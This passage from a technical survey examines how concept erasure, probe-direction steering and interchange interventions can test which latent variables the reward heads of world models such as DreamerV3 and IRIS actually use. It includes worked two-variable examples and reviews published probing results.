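When the paper repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly decodable. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, after which a linear classifier could not recover the tags. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so the two methods gave different answers about where the information mattered. In Elazar and colleagues' own INLP run, the damage peaked at layer 11, so the settings matter as well as the method. A similar comparison on the language model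 LLaMA 7B used prediction loss, measured in bits per byte of text. Erasing part of speech at every layer raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method called SAL. Deleting random subspaces left it at 0.69. Both erasers had a much larger effect than the random control, but the final loss with SAL was nearly double that with LEACE, so a random control doesn't establish that an eraser removed only its target.

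### Why erasure blames the wrong variable

In the two-entry example, the covariances with $g$ are $(1,\,0.95)$ and the probe's estimate is $g$ itself. LEACE therefore gives

$$r(g,e)=(0,\;e-0.95g)$$

The head now outputs $0.95e-0.9025g$. This output has zero covariance with $g$ and a variance of $0.9025\times0.0975=0.088$, so the head's $R^2$ drops from 0.90 to about $-0.09$. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the head had relied on $g$.

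LEACE works as designed here. The head uses a proxy that contains information about $g$, so no method can remove all linear information about $g$ without altering that proxy. INLP does no better. Its first round removes $g$ and its second removes $e$, after which the head's output is constant and its $R^2$ is 0.

The usual controls don't catch the error. In a larger latent state, deleting one random direction would hardly affect the head, so the comparison would make the false result look more convincing. To check whether an erasure removed too much, Elazar and colleagues give the network the true value of the erased property, retrain the layers that follow, and treat a full recovery as evidence that the property accounts for the damage. Given $g$, the retrained head would score 1, better than before the erasure, so the false conclusion would pass this control too. Elazar and colleagues warn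 that their classifiers may pick up features that merely correlate with the label, and they advise caution about causal interpretations.

Preserving the latent state's covariance with the proxy during the erasure doesn't preserve the values that the head receives. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes an eraser called SPLINCE that keeps the latent state's covariance with a chosen label. Using it to erase $g$ and protect $e$ would turn the second entry into $(e-0.95g)/0.0975$. The entry's covariance with $e$ would still be 1, but its variance would grow from 1 to about 10, and the head's $R^2$ would be about $-9.3$.

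Fitting the eraser on states in which $g$ and $e$ vary independently does work, because the covariances with $g$ are then $(1,0)$, so LEACE changes only the first entry and the head's output doesn't change. For the coin game, this means fitting it on the constructed levels, which cover all four combinations of coin and wall contact.

Erasure can also miss a variable that the head uses. Suppose the latent state records the agent's position $p$ and the coin's position $q$, which are independent and equally likely to be $-1$ or $+1$. Contact happens when they match. The average latent state is $(0,0)$ whether or not there is contact, so LEACE finds nothing to erase and leaves the state unchanged. A head with a hidden layer can still compute the product $pq$ and predict the reward perfectly. Since Dreamer's reward head has hidden layers, finding that erasure makes no difference is evidence only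 against linear use. The *LEACE* paper conjectures that preventing every nonlinear predictor from recovering a variable, without doing other damage, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data are generated.

### Steering along a probe's direction

Steering adds a vector to the latent state instead of removing information. For a linear probe with weights $\mathbf w$, the smallest edit that raises the probe's estimate by $\delta$ is

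$$s'=s+\delta\,\frac{\mathbf w}{\lVert\mathbf w\rVert^2}$$

The researcher applies this edit to many test states, with several positive and negative values of $\delta$, and records the signed change in predicted reward. If contact with the coin earns 10 points, adding contact should raise the prediction and removing it should lower it. The sign matters because the absolute change will grow with the size of almost any edit.

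Edits of the same length in random directions serve as the control. In a latent state with 272 entries, a random direction has a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{272}\approx0.06$ with the reward gradient, so small random edits will move the prediction by about 6% of the most that any edit of that length could. If an edit along the probe direction moves the prediction no more than that, the test gives no evidence that the reward head is especially sensitive to that direction. A second set of control directions, made from differences between randomly chosen pairs of real latent states and scaled to the same length, is also useful because a uniformly random vector can push a latent state to values that never occur in practice. Zhang reports no random-direction control of either kind for a steering test on a world model.

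Any flaw in the probe also affects steering, including a difference between the probe's weights and the direction in which the latent state really moves. In the two-entry example, an exact probe has weights $(1,0)$, and steering along them correctly leaves the prediction unchanged. A ridge probe with a penalty of $\lambda=0.1$ has weights of about $(0.64,\,0.31)$, because the penalty favours spreading weight across correlated entries. Its $R^2$ is still about 0.99, which doesn't reveal the problem, but steering along its weights changes $e$ as well as $g$ and moves the predicted reward. Redundant copies of a variable cause the opposite error, as they do with gradients, and steering then has no effect.

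The edited latent state also has to be one the head could plausibly receive. Adding a vector to DreamerV3's categorical $z$ gives an input that never occurs. It is safer to steer $h$ and to change $z$ only by switching whole categories. For continuous entries, a common check is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a latent state lies from the mean $\mu$ relative to the covariance $\Sigma$ of ordinary latent states:

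$$d^2=(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

In the example, the average $d^2$ is 2, and a state with $g=e=1$ has a $d^2$ of about 1. Flipping $g$ to $-1$ while holding $e$ at 1 raises it to 40. If the latent states are normally distributed, only about two in a billion lie that far out. The range check would therefore reject the edit that best separates the reward variable from its proxy, and this conflict worsens as the correlation gets stronger. A smaller edit can avoid the conflict. Lowering $g$ from 1 to 0.5 gives a $d^2$ of about 3.1, which is not unusual, and the true reward falls by 0.5 while the prediction does not change. If an edit has to be large, the researcher can fit $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ to latent states from constructed levels, though the head may not have been trained on such latents.

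Two further checks take little effort. Probes for the other labelled variables should give the same values before and after the edit. Dreamer also has a decoder, so the researcher can look at the image decoded from the edited latent state and see whether anything besides the coin has changed.

### Networks whose behaviour followed the edits

The best-known early success involved Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal Othello moves from lists of moves alone. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained nonlinear probes to decode each square of the board. They then altered the activations until the probe decoded a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to match it, even when no legal game could reach that position. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that linear probes worked too, provided the labels were "mine"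 and "the opponent's" instead of black and white, and that adding the probes' vectors to the activations was enough to change the predictions. A linear probe can evidently fail because the researcher has labeled a variable differently from how the network encodes it.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied steering to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The agent has no explicit world model and no reward head. Its recurrent memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Linear probes on a square's 32 numbers in a layer predicted whether the agent would later step onto that square or push a box off it, and in which direction.

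To test whether these predictions guided the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" at the squares of the short route, and the vector for the direction of the long route at its start. They repeated the "never" edits at every step because the network updates its memory after each observation. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar length. Each result is an average over five probes and 200 levels.

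| Memory layer | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes worked clearly better than random vectors, but the random vectors still sent the agent the long way round in about 30% of cases, probably because almost any disturbance on the short route can put the agent off it. Results also varied widely between random vectors. In layer 3, the standard deviation across the five was 37.9 points around a mean of 27.8, so at least one must have succeeded on more than two-thirds of the levels. Testing only one random vector could therefore have been very misleading. Five is still few, and there is no reason not to use hundreds for a reward head, since each trial takes only one pass through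 a small network.

Bush and colleagues also decoded the agent's plan after the edits and found, in the examples they show, that it now followed the long route. This makes it less likely that the edits merely confused the agent. A researcher can run a similar check on a world model by editing the latent state at one step, rolling the model forward, and checking whether probes on the later latent states, as well as the reward at the edited step, agree with the change.

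### Swapping parts between matched states

Interchange doesn't require the researcher to guess how far to push the latent state, because the new values come from a real one. The simulator supplies matched pairs:

1. Save the simulator in a state $A$. Make a copy, $B$, and change one variable in it, for example by moving the coin out of the agent's reach.
2. Take the same action in both and record the true rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$.
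3. Compute the latent states $s_A$ and $s_B$ and run the reward head on each.
4. Copy the part that encodes the variable from $s_B$ into $s_A$, and run the head on the result.

If the columns of a matrix $V$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the part in question, the edited latent state is

$$s_A'=s_A+VV^{\top}(s_B-s_A)$$

The comparison in step 3 can locate a failure before any editing. If moving the coin changes the true reward but not the predicted reward, either the encoder didn't preserve the coin's position or the head didn't use it. Probing the two latent states can show which. The swap in step 4 then tests whether a particular part of the latent state is responsible for the head's response.

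A convenient score is the change in predicted reward as a fraction of the true change:

$$\frac{\hat r(s_A')-\hat r(s_A)}{r_B-r_A}$$

A head that uses the variable correctly scores 1, and a head that ignores it scores 0. For a proxy, the true reward does not change, so the researcher should report only the change in prediction. In the two-entry example, swapping $g$ between states gives a score of 0, and swapping $e$ moves the prediction by 0.95 per unit of difference although the true reward stays the same. Both results are correct and need no fitted eraser or probe, but the swaps require knowing which entry holds which variable. In a real latent state, that knowledge comes from a probe or from averaging the differences $s_B-s_A$ over many matched pairs.

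Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, present a software library, WorldModelLens, that can replay a recorded trajectory through a world model with chosen activations overwritten. It scores a swap by a recovery rate,

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $m$ is some output of the model on a clean run, on a corrupted run, and on the corrupted run with one activation restored. This is useful for locating information, but it is the wrong score for judging a reward head. It compares the model with itself and not with the environment, so a head that pays for touching the wall could get a perfect 1 when the researcher restores the wall. The library also clips the rate to lie between 0 and 1. A swap that pushes the prediction in the wrong direction would therefore look the same as one that does nothing.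 Challagundla and colleagues demonstrate the full set of analyses on I-JEPA, an image model that has no reward head.

Some variables don't allow pairs of states that differ in only that variable. In LunarLander, a researcher can't switch on a leg's contact with the ground while the leg is in the air without creating a state that the physics would never produce. The best options are to change the height, let the simulator compute the contact, and treat the two as a single change, or to find pairs that share a height but differ in terrain.

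### The problem of recurrent history

Resetting a simulator sets the current state but supplies no history, and Dreamer's latent state depends on both. A model started directly in state $B$ will have a different memory $h_t$ from one that reached $A$ by playing, for reasons unrelated to the coin.

One solution is to play a single episode up to the step before the one being tested, and move the coin only in the last observation. Both versions then share the same memory $h_t$, which doesn't depend on the current observation, and differ only in $z_t$. But the memory records a coin by the wall while the new image shows it elsewhere, and coins never moved between frames in training. The encoder computes $z_t$ from both, so it may partly ignore the new image or encode something unusual. A large gap between $z_t$ and the dynamics predictor's output is a warning sign of this.

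Alternatively, the coin can be in a different place from the start of the episode, with the same actions and the same random numbers for sampling $z$ in both versions. The coin then doesn't jump mid-episode, and the model could reach both latent states in ordinary play on such a level. But $h_t$ now differs too, so a swap has to cover the relevant parts of both vectors. Copying only $z_t$ would combine the history from one version with the present from the other. The same actions can also leave the agent in different places if it collides with the coin in only one version.

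It makes sense to run both designs and compare the results. If the predicted reward follows the coin's position when the coin has been there all along, but not when the coin has just jumped there, the head probably gets the position from memory. Sampling makes $z_t$ noisy, so it helps to draw it many times and average the predicted rewards. For MuZero, the researcher swaps the latent state that precedes the transition and holds the action fixed.

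An edit is also temporary. On the posterior path, the next observation restores the coin that the edit removed. This doesn't matter when testing the reward at one step, but a test of how an edit affects predicted rewards over a whole rollout needs to repeat the edit, as Bush and colleagues did.

### Can a swap create the effect it seems to find?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is an alternative to probe directions and averaged differences for choosing $V$. It uses gradient descent to look for a direction that, when swapped, changes the network's output in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can succeed by finding a direction that the network doesn't normally use.

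Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden units:

$$\mathbf h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\,h_2+1\cdot h_3=x$$

Normally, only the third unit determines the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second can affect the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant. Suppose the input is 1, and we replace the hidden state's component along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the direction halfway between the first two units, with the component from an input of 5. The hidden state becomes $(3,2,1)$ and the output is $2\cdot2+1=5$, the same as for an input of 5, even though the third unit hasn't changed. The difference between the two inputs came from the disconnected unit, and the edit passed it to the dormant one.

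The same thing could happen with a reward head if the latent state encoded the coin along a direction that doesn't affect the head's output. A search for "the coin direction" could combine that direction with another that does affect the output, but along which the latent state never varies in practice. Swapping values along the combined direction would then change the predicted reward as if the head used the coin.

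To check whether the direction is genuine, Makelov and colleagues split it into the part that can't affect the next layer (the null space) and the part that can (the row space), then repeat the swap with the second part alone. If the direction is genuine, the effect should survive. They tried this on GPT-2 Small, using sentences that mention two people and that the network has to end with the right person's name. The swapped variable was which name came first. The table gives the average reduction in the network's preference for the right name, and a value above 100% means the network came to prefer the wrong one.

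| What they swapped | In a middle layer that later layers can bypass | In the stream that all later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | $-8\%$ | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its row-space part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Swapping one direction in the middle layer seems to have a large effect, although swapping the whole layer has none. Most of that effect disappears when the direction's null-space part is removed. In the shared stream, all three swaps roughly agree. Makelov and colleagues could find an effective direction in the middle layer even after replacing its weights with random ones. They recommend searching for directions at bottlenecks, where all the information has to pass.

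In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, object to the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They argue that nothing keeps the activations from real inputs out of the next layer's null space, so a good direction will usually have a null-space part too. They also point out that swapping the middle-layer direction changed GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half is significant. The low success rate also matters less for their other experiment, on factual recall, where the directions they found changed the network's answers but the row-space parts did not.

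Wu and colleagues' main technical argument is that the check rejects even the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees is genuine. The unit's direction is $(0,0,1)$, and its row-space part is $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. Swapping from 5 into 1 along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But Makelov and colleagues define swaps for directions of length 1, and the row-space part is shorter than that. After rescaling it to length 1, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. In a footnote to their reply, Wu and colleagues claim that rescaling would make the mismatch worse, but this calculation shows that it removes the mismatch.

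That doesn't let the check detect the illusory swap in this network, because the illusory direction passes too. Its row-space part, rescaled, also gives 5. Because the network has one output, its row space is the line spanned by $(0,2,1)$, so every direction that affects the output has the same row-space part up to scale.

For a reward head, this check belongs on the first layer, not on the final output. The researcher can calculate the directions that this layer ignores, such as the 16 or more in Smolyanskiy and Shock's head, and remove them exactly. The latent state is also the kind of bottleneck that Makelov and colleagues recommend, since the head receives nothing else. The head's hidden layers are riskier to edit. If the last one has 256 units and feeds one output, 255 of its 256 directions are disconnected from that output.

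Choosing directions without using the head's output also helps. A direction from a probe or an average of matched differences can still be wrong, but it was not selected for its effect on predicted reward. If a researcher uses a search such as DAS, repeating it on a copy of the head with random weights will show how easily the search succeeds when there is nothing to find.

Both swaps in the papers' small network produce hidden states outside the normal range. Real inputs only produce states of the form $(x,0,x)$, but the illusory swap gives $(3,2,1)$ and the genuine one gives $(1,0,5)$. The first and third units are always equal on real inputs, just as the coin was always at the wall in the coin game's training levels. In a simulator, though, the researcher can build a level with the coin in the middle, encode it, and compare the real latent state with the edited one. If the reward head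 gives the same prediction for both, and that prediction differs from the one for the unedited state, it is hard to argue that the edit created the effect.

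## Results on Dreamer and other predictive world models

Researchers have mostly studied Dreamer-type world models with probes, and have rarely edited a reward variable in the latent state to see how the reward head's output changes. The published results therefore show more about which variables these models encode, and why, than about which ones the reward head uses.

### What training on reward adds to the latent state

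Vakalis built an environment to measure how reward training changes what a DreamerV3-style model encodes. The task depends only on a few slowly changing numbers, the task coordinates, which a fixed formula turns into a 64-by-64 image. The image also contains a distractor, a pattern unrelated to the task that varies so much that it dominates the reconstruction loss.

Vakalis first added an output head trained to predict the task coordinates. When the head received both $h$ and $z$, as DreamerV3's own reward head does, it got the coordinates from $h$, and $z$ continued to encode the distractor. Anyone who probed only $z$ in this model would have wrongly concluded that the head had no access to the coordinates. When the head received only $z$, the coordinates were encoded there, and the $R^2$ of a linear probe on $z$ rose from 0.547 to 0.877 as Vakalis increased the weight of the head's loss.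 With two coordinates and shuffled targets, the probe's $R^2$ fell to $-0.040$, but the distractor was still decodable at 0.395, so the encoder was working.

Reward is a single number, so Vakalis next trained the value head on one fixed weighted sum of four task coordinates. For comparison, other models learned to predict all four coordinates or the distractor.

| Training target | What the probe had to recover | $R^2$ |
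|---|---|---|
| One weighted sum | All four coordinates | 0.099 |
| One weighted sum | That weighted sum | 0.487 |
| All four coordinates | All four coordinates | 0.765 |
| The distractor | The distractor | 0.874 |

The model trained on the weighted sum seems to have learned the sum and little else. If the four coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a latent state that encodes only the weighted sum, with an $R^2$ of 0.487, would give an $R^2$ of $0.487/4\approx0.12$ for all four together. The measured value is close to this, at 0.099.

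Suppose an agent's reward were a lander's height plus its speed, and neither was easy to see. A latent state that encoded only the sum would be enough to predict the reward perfectly, but separate probes for height and speed would score poorly. It is therefore worth probing for the combinations of variables in the reward function as well as the individual variables.

The models in the table differed in the form of their heads as well as in their targets, so Vakalis ran a cleaner test that varied only the number of independent targets. If $L$ is the vector of task coordinates, $\Sigma_L$ its covariance matrix, and each column of $U$ contains the weights of one sum, the targets and their "supervision rank" are

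$$Y=U^{\top}L,\qquad r_{\text{sup}}=\operatorname{rank}\big(U^{\top}\Sigma_L U\big)$$

Adding a copy of an existing target does not raise the rank. A coordinate counted as encoded if its probe score cleared the baselines described earlier. The results for the value head are averages over three training seeds:

| Independent targets | Coordinates encoded | $R^2$ for all four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.110 |
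| 2 | 2 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.545 |

An auxiliary prediction head gave the same counts with higher scores. The total value loss grew with the number of targets, which could have produced the pattern. However, increasing the weight of a single target on the auxiliary head still installed only one coordinate. The counts are less certain for individual seeds. In one model with two targets, a coordinate that neither target covered passed some versions of the threshold.

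Vakalis does not read this as evidence against value equivalence, since a model can learn from many value functions at once. It also does not follow that every reward installs only one direction, because these targets were linear and most rewards are nonlinear. Distance to a goal, for example, depends mainly on the horizontal offset in some places and on the vertical offset in others. Vakalis treats how to count directions for such rewards as an open problem.

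### Variables that the model encodes without reward

Reward training made a difference in those experiments because the distractor had crowded out the task coordinates. In another of Vakalis's environments, all four coordinates are visible in every frame, and a small network can decode them from a single one with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. The model encoded all four whether it learned from reconstruction alone, from reconstruction and one value target, or from a full set of value targets. Posterior and imagined latents gave the same results within noise. In every pair of seeds, the agent with one value target earned at least 90% of the return of the agent with the full set.

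The coin in the coin game is visible too, so training on reward may likewise add nothing to its encoding.

A model can also encode a variable for reasons other than reconstruction. When a cue appeared early in an episode and then vanished, the model kept it in its recurrent memory without any task objective, though the trace faded over time. Vakalis also built an environment with a hidden constant, comparable to friction, that can be inferred from how the environment responds to actions but not from any single frame. A reward-free model encoded this constant, and the probe score dropped to the no-information baseline when Vakalis masked the actions or swapped them between episodes.

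Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, provide related evidence from more demanding tasks. Each of their DreamerV3 agents explored using one of 24 artificial rewards, such as a bonus for surprising observations, instead of the task reward. A separate network learned to predict the task reward from the latent state. Its gradients never reached the world model, so it was a probe for reward, though the study does not call it one. A task policy then learned in imagination from this network's predictions.

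These agents explored each of 25 control tasks for a million steps, observing joint readings and similar measurements. Many then performed as well as agents trained on the task reward throughout, so the latent states evidently contained enough information about reward to train a good policy. In Craftax Classic, a game of gathering materials and crafting tools in which the agent sees only images, the best method reached 51% of the reward-trained agent's score.

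The 51% is hard to interpret because Keller and colleagues report returns, not the accuracy of the reward predictor. The latent state might lack a reward variable, exploration might have produced too few examples of the rarer achievements, or the policy might have been poor. Comparing predicted and actual rewards directly would help separate these explanations. The models also received some information about the task, since they still learned to predict whether an episode would continue.

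### When an available variable is missing

A latent state can also lack a variable that the observations contain. Vakalis tested this with a hidden coefficient that sets how strongly one part of the observation depends on its own previous value. A single frame contains no information about the coefficient, but a ridge probe on products of successive frames recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.81. Neither linear nor multilayer probes recovered it from the encoder's output, $h$, $z$, or $h$ and $z$ together. Their scores stayed within about 0.02 of zero, while probes for a known function of the same states scored 0.85 to 1.0.

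The likely explanation is that tracking the coefficient perfectly would have reduced the model's training loss by only about a third of one percent. When Vakalis added a head that had to predict the coefficient, a probe on the latent state scored 0.778 in one run. In a second run, the head memorised its training episodes, and the latent state came to encode the coefficient only when the head's loss had ten times the weight. These exploratory results come from one synthetic environment, but they suggest that a reward variable with only a slight effect on the training loss could be encoded by one agent but not by another.

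The size of that effect is a poor guide to which source a model uses when two sources provide the same variable. In another experiment, the model could get a parameter either directly from each frame or by inferring it from the response to known inputs. Both sources carried the true variable, unlike the coin and the wall. Vakalis measured how much the loss would rise without each source and predicted that the model would use the one whose removal raised it more. The model used the frame in both settings tested, even the one where removing the other source would have raised the loss more. It could have used that other source, because a model trained without the frame information encoded the parameter with an $R^2$ of 0.897.

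The differences between training runs mentioned earlier appeared at a setting where the second source was just becoming detectable. Vakalis trained the same model on the same data 20 times, and the probe passed its threshold in nine runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 68% for the true pass rate. None of the 20 runs had passed a quarter of the way through training. A negative result from a single agent can therefore be due to the random seed.

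A low probe score can also be due to the experiment. In *Investigating the Understanding of Spatio-temporal Information in World Models*, Nonaka, Imadate and Ogawa trained DreamerV3 on Crafter, the game on which Craftax Classic is based. They probed the stochastic latent $z$ and the recurrent state $h$ for the agent's map coordinates and the time elapsed in the episode. Probes on $z$ recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ between 0.21 and 0.25, while probes on $h$ scored about zero. Neither vector gave a useful estimate of elapsed time.

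Nonaka and colleagues collected the vectors they probed by passing randomly sampled images through the model. The memory $h$ depends on earlier inputs, so if the images were passed in without their histories, $h$ contained no relevant information about the past. That would explain why the probes failed to decode the coordinates from $h$, and also why they failed to decode time. Nonaka and colleagues suggest that $h$ encodes the information nonlinearly because multilayer probes did better on it, but their tables don't support this for the coordinates, where the $R^2$ for $h$ was slightly negative with linear probes and a little more negative with multilayer ones.

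Reward in Crafter comes mainly from achievements such as gathering materials, and neither coordinates nor elapsed time determines it. In *Distilling Symbols from Perceptual World Models*, Saldyt and Zand chose more relevant variables, the types of material around the agent. They found that many entries of $h$ correlate with these materials, so $h$ seems to contain information about the scene. However, their comparison is visual, and they report no held-out scores.

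### Accurate probes and inaccurate rollouts

For continuous control, the most thorough evidence comes from Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, who compared DreamerV3 with two models that have no decoder. TD-MPC2 learns from reward, value and its own latent predictions, and plans its actions. LeWorldModel learns only to predict its next latent state, without receiving reward. The tasks were CartPole, a version of Reacher, and pendulum swing-up.

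Multilayer probes recovered positions and angles well. In most conditions, their error was 0% to 7% of that of a probe trained on shuffled targets. Velocities were harder to recover, with errors at 3% to 22% of that baseline, and models trained on images did much worse than models that received the simulator's state.

These variables are close to a full list of what matters for reward in CartPole, where reward depends on the pole's angle and angular velocity, the cart's position and the action. The probes show that DreamerV3's posterior latents contain most of this information. Dreamer's policy learns from imagined latents, however, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also measured how well a rollout matched the latents computed later from real observations:

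$$\text{LRC}(H)=R^2\big(z_H,\hat z_H\big)$$

LRC stands for latent rollout consistency. $z_H$ is the model's whole latent vector after $H$ real observations, and $\hat z_H$ is the model's prediction of $z_H$ from the start of the episode, given the same actions. The table shows results for CartPole after ten steps. In the rows marked "plus velocity", the model also received the true velocities whenever it encoded an image, but not during the rollout.

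| Model | Input | LRC, 10 steps | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 2.3% |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| DreamerV3 | Images plus velocity | 37.9% | 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2 | Images | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | Images plus velocity | 80.8% | 1.9% |
| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| LeWorldModel | Images | 96.7% | 10.2% |
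| LeWorldModel | Images plus velocity | 99.6% | 1.3% |

With images as input, all three models had velocity errors of around 10%, but their rollouts ranged from excellent to poor, so probe scores on posterior latents don't predict how accurate a model's rollouts will be. Supplying the velocities greatly improved TD-MPC2's rollouts but made DreamerV3's worse. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that DreamerV3's rollouts got worse partly because it receives the velocities when it computes posterior latents but not during rollouts.

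Rollout quality did not predict task performance either. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve the tasks despite very low consistency. LeWorldModel had the best rollouts but earned only 151 points per CartPole episode from images, compared with 757 from the true state. DreamerV3 may succeed partly because a trained Dreamer agent acts on posterior latents, so inaccurate rollouts can harm it only through training. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also suggest that the task-trained models may have learned task-specific shortcuts, or that their policy and value networks compensate for bad predictions.

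Low consistency doesn't prove that a model predicts reward badly, because the measure covers every entry of the latent vector, weighted by variance, including entries the reward head may ignore. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also decoded the pole's angle from some image-based rollouts and found that it departed from the real trajectory within 30 steps. This is more worrying because reward depends on the angle. They did not compare predicted rewards with real ones, which would have settled whether the model predicts reward badly.

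LeWorldModel has no reward head, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a probe in its place to let it plan. They trained a network to decode the simulator's state from the model's latents, froze it, and scored each imagined trajectory by the distance between the decoded states and the goal. They also chose which variables the planner used, which for CartPole were the cart's position and the pole's angle. The planner still failed from images. Planning with the right variables can fail if the model predicts their values incorrectly or the planner doesn't look far enough ahead.

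Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also separated transition error from encoder error by planning in CartPole with the true simulator instead of a learned model. When they added noise to the simulator's transitions, the state remained perfectly decodable ($R^2 = 1$), but reward fell as the noise increased. When they instead added noise to the encoder, decoding stayed good and reward could stay high even as rollout consistency collapsed.

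*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) found a similar gap between probe accuracy and task success among variants of LeWorldModel on PushT, the task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. Linear probes recovered the state from four working variants with an $R^2$ of 0.89 or 0.90, but the variants' success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. A fifth variant, trained without the term that keeps the latents from collapsing, had a probe score of $-6.14$ and succeeded 2% of the time. Probe scores therefore distinguished the failed variant from the others but did not separate the working ones by success rate.

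Fewer studies probe imagined latents directly. *StarWM* (2026) does so for a Dreamer-style model over 15 imagined steps. In its environment, the object moves in a straight line and bounces off the walls whatever the agent does, so the correct position label for each step can be computed even though the model imagines random actions instead of replaying recorded ones.

### Pushing the latent state of an Atari model

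Besides decoding, Zhang changed the activations of a world model, though not of a Dreamer agent. The study covers two models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND, a diffusion model, generates the next frame by removing noise. The table gives the $R^2$ for Breakout from each model's best layer.

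| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | $-1.31$ | $-0.48$ | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| Untrained network | $-1.21$ | $-1.22$ | $-1.14$ | $-1.18$ |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| IRIS, multilayer probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.9987 | 0.9999 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND, multilayer probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.9994 | 0.9998 |

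The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are weak evidence of learning, because probes on raw pixels do almost as well. The results for the ball are more informative, because a player earns points in Breakout when the ball hits a brick, so reward depends on where the ball is and which bricks remain. The ball's vertical position was the hardest variable to decode from both models, and Zhang did not probe for the bricks.

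The comparison with raw pixels probably exaggerates how much the models improved on the image. The pixel probe scored $-1.31$, far worse than guessing the mean, which means that it fitted noise. A 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 values, more than the 8,000 frames in each training fold, and Zhang used the same weak penalty for every input. The untrained network's results suggest the same problem. Random layers usually preserve much of their input, yet the network scored $-1.14$ for the paddle, while the pixels scored 0.9989. Tuning the penalty separately for each input would have made both baselines more credible.

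Zhang's "selectivity gap" is the multilayer probe's score minus the linear probe's, so a smaller gap suggests a more linear encoding. For the ball's horizontal position, the gap at the best layers was 0.06 in IRIS and 0.10 in DIAMOND. It was much larger in one of DIAMOND's later layers, where a linear probe scored $-0.27$ and a multilayer probe 0.91.

To test whether IRIS uses the probed representations, Zhang pushed the hidden state in the middle of its transformer along each probe's weight vector. Zhang measured the resulting change in the predicted next-token probabilities by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The correlation between the size of the push and the divergence was about 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations.

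A correlation that high is what almost any direction would produce. For a push of size $\alpha$ along a unit vector $\mathbf u$, the divergence is approximately

$$\text{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,\mathbf u^{\top}F\,\mathbf u$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the token probabilities with respect to the hidden state. The direction affects only the constant in front of $\alpha^2$. If the pushes are evenly spread between zero and some maximum, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is $\sqrt{15}/4\approx0.97$, whatever the constant. The approximation holds for small changes, and the divergences at a push of 40 were indeed small, at 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. A random direction would probably have given a correlation of about 0.97 too, which is why the missing random-direction control matters.

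The size of the effect could be more informative than the correlation. Zhang infers from the sixteenfold difference between paddle and ball that the model relies more on the paddle. But pushes of equal length can change the two probes' estimates by very different amounts, so the effects would need to be compared per unit of movement on the screen. The divergence also has no sign, so it doesn't measure which way the prediction changed. A better test would check whether pushing the ball to the right makes the model predict a ball further to the right.

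These results do not cover predicted reward. IRIS's transformer also outputs reward, so the same interventions could have tested it. In DIAMOND, a separate network predicts reward, so a variable found in the image generator's layers is not an input to the reward prediction.

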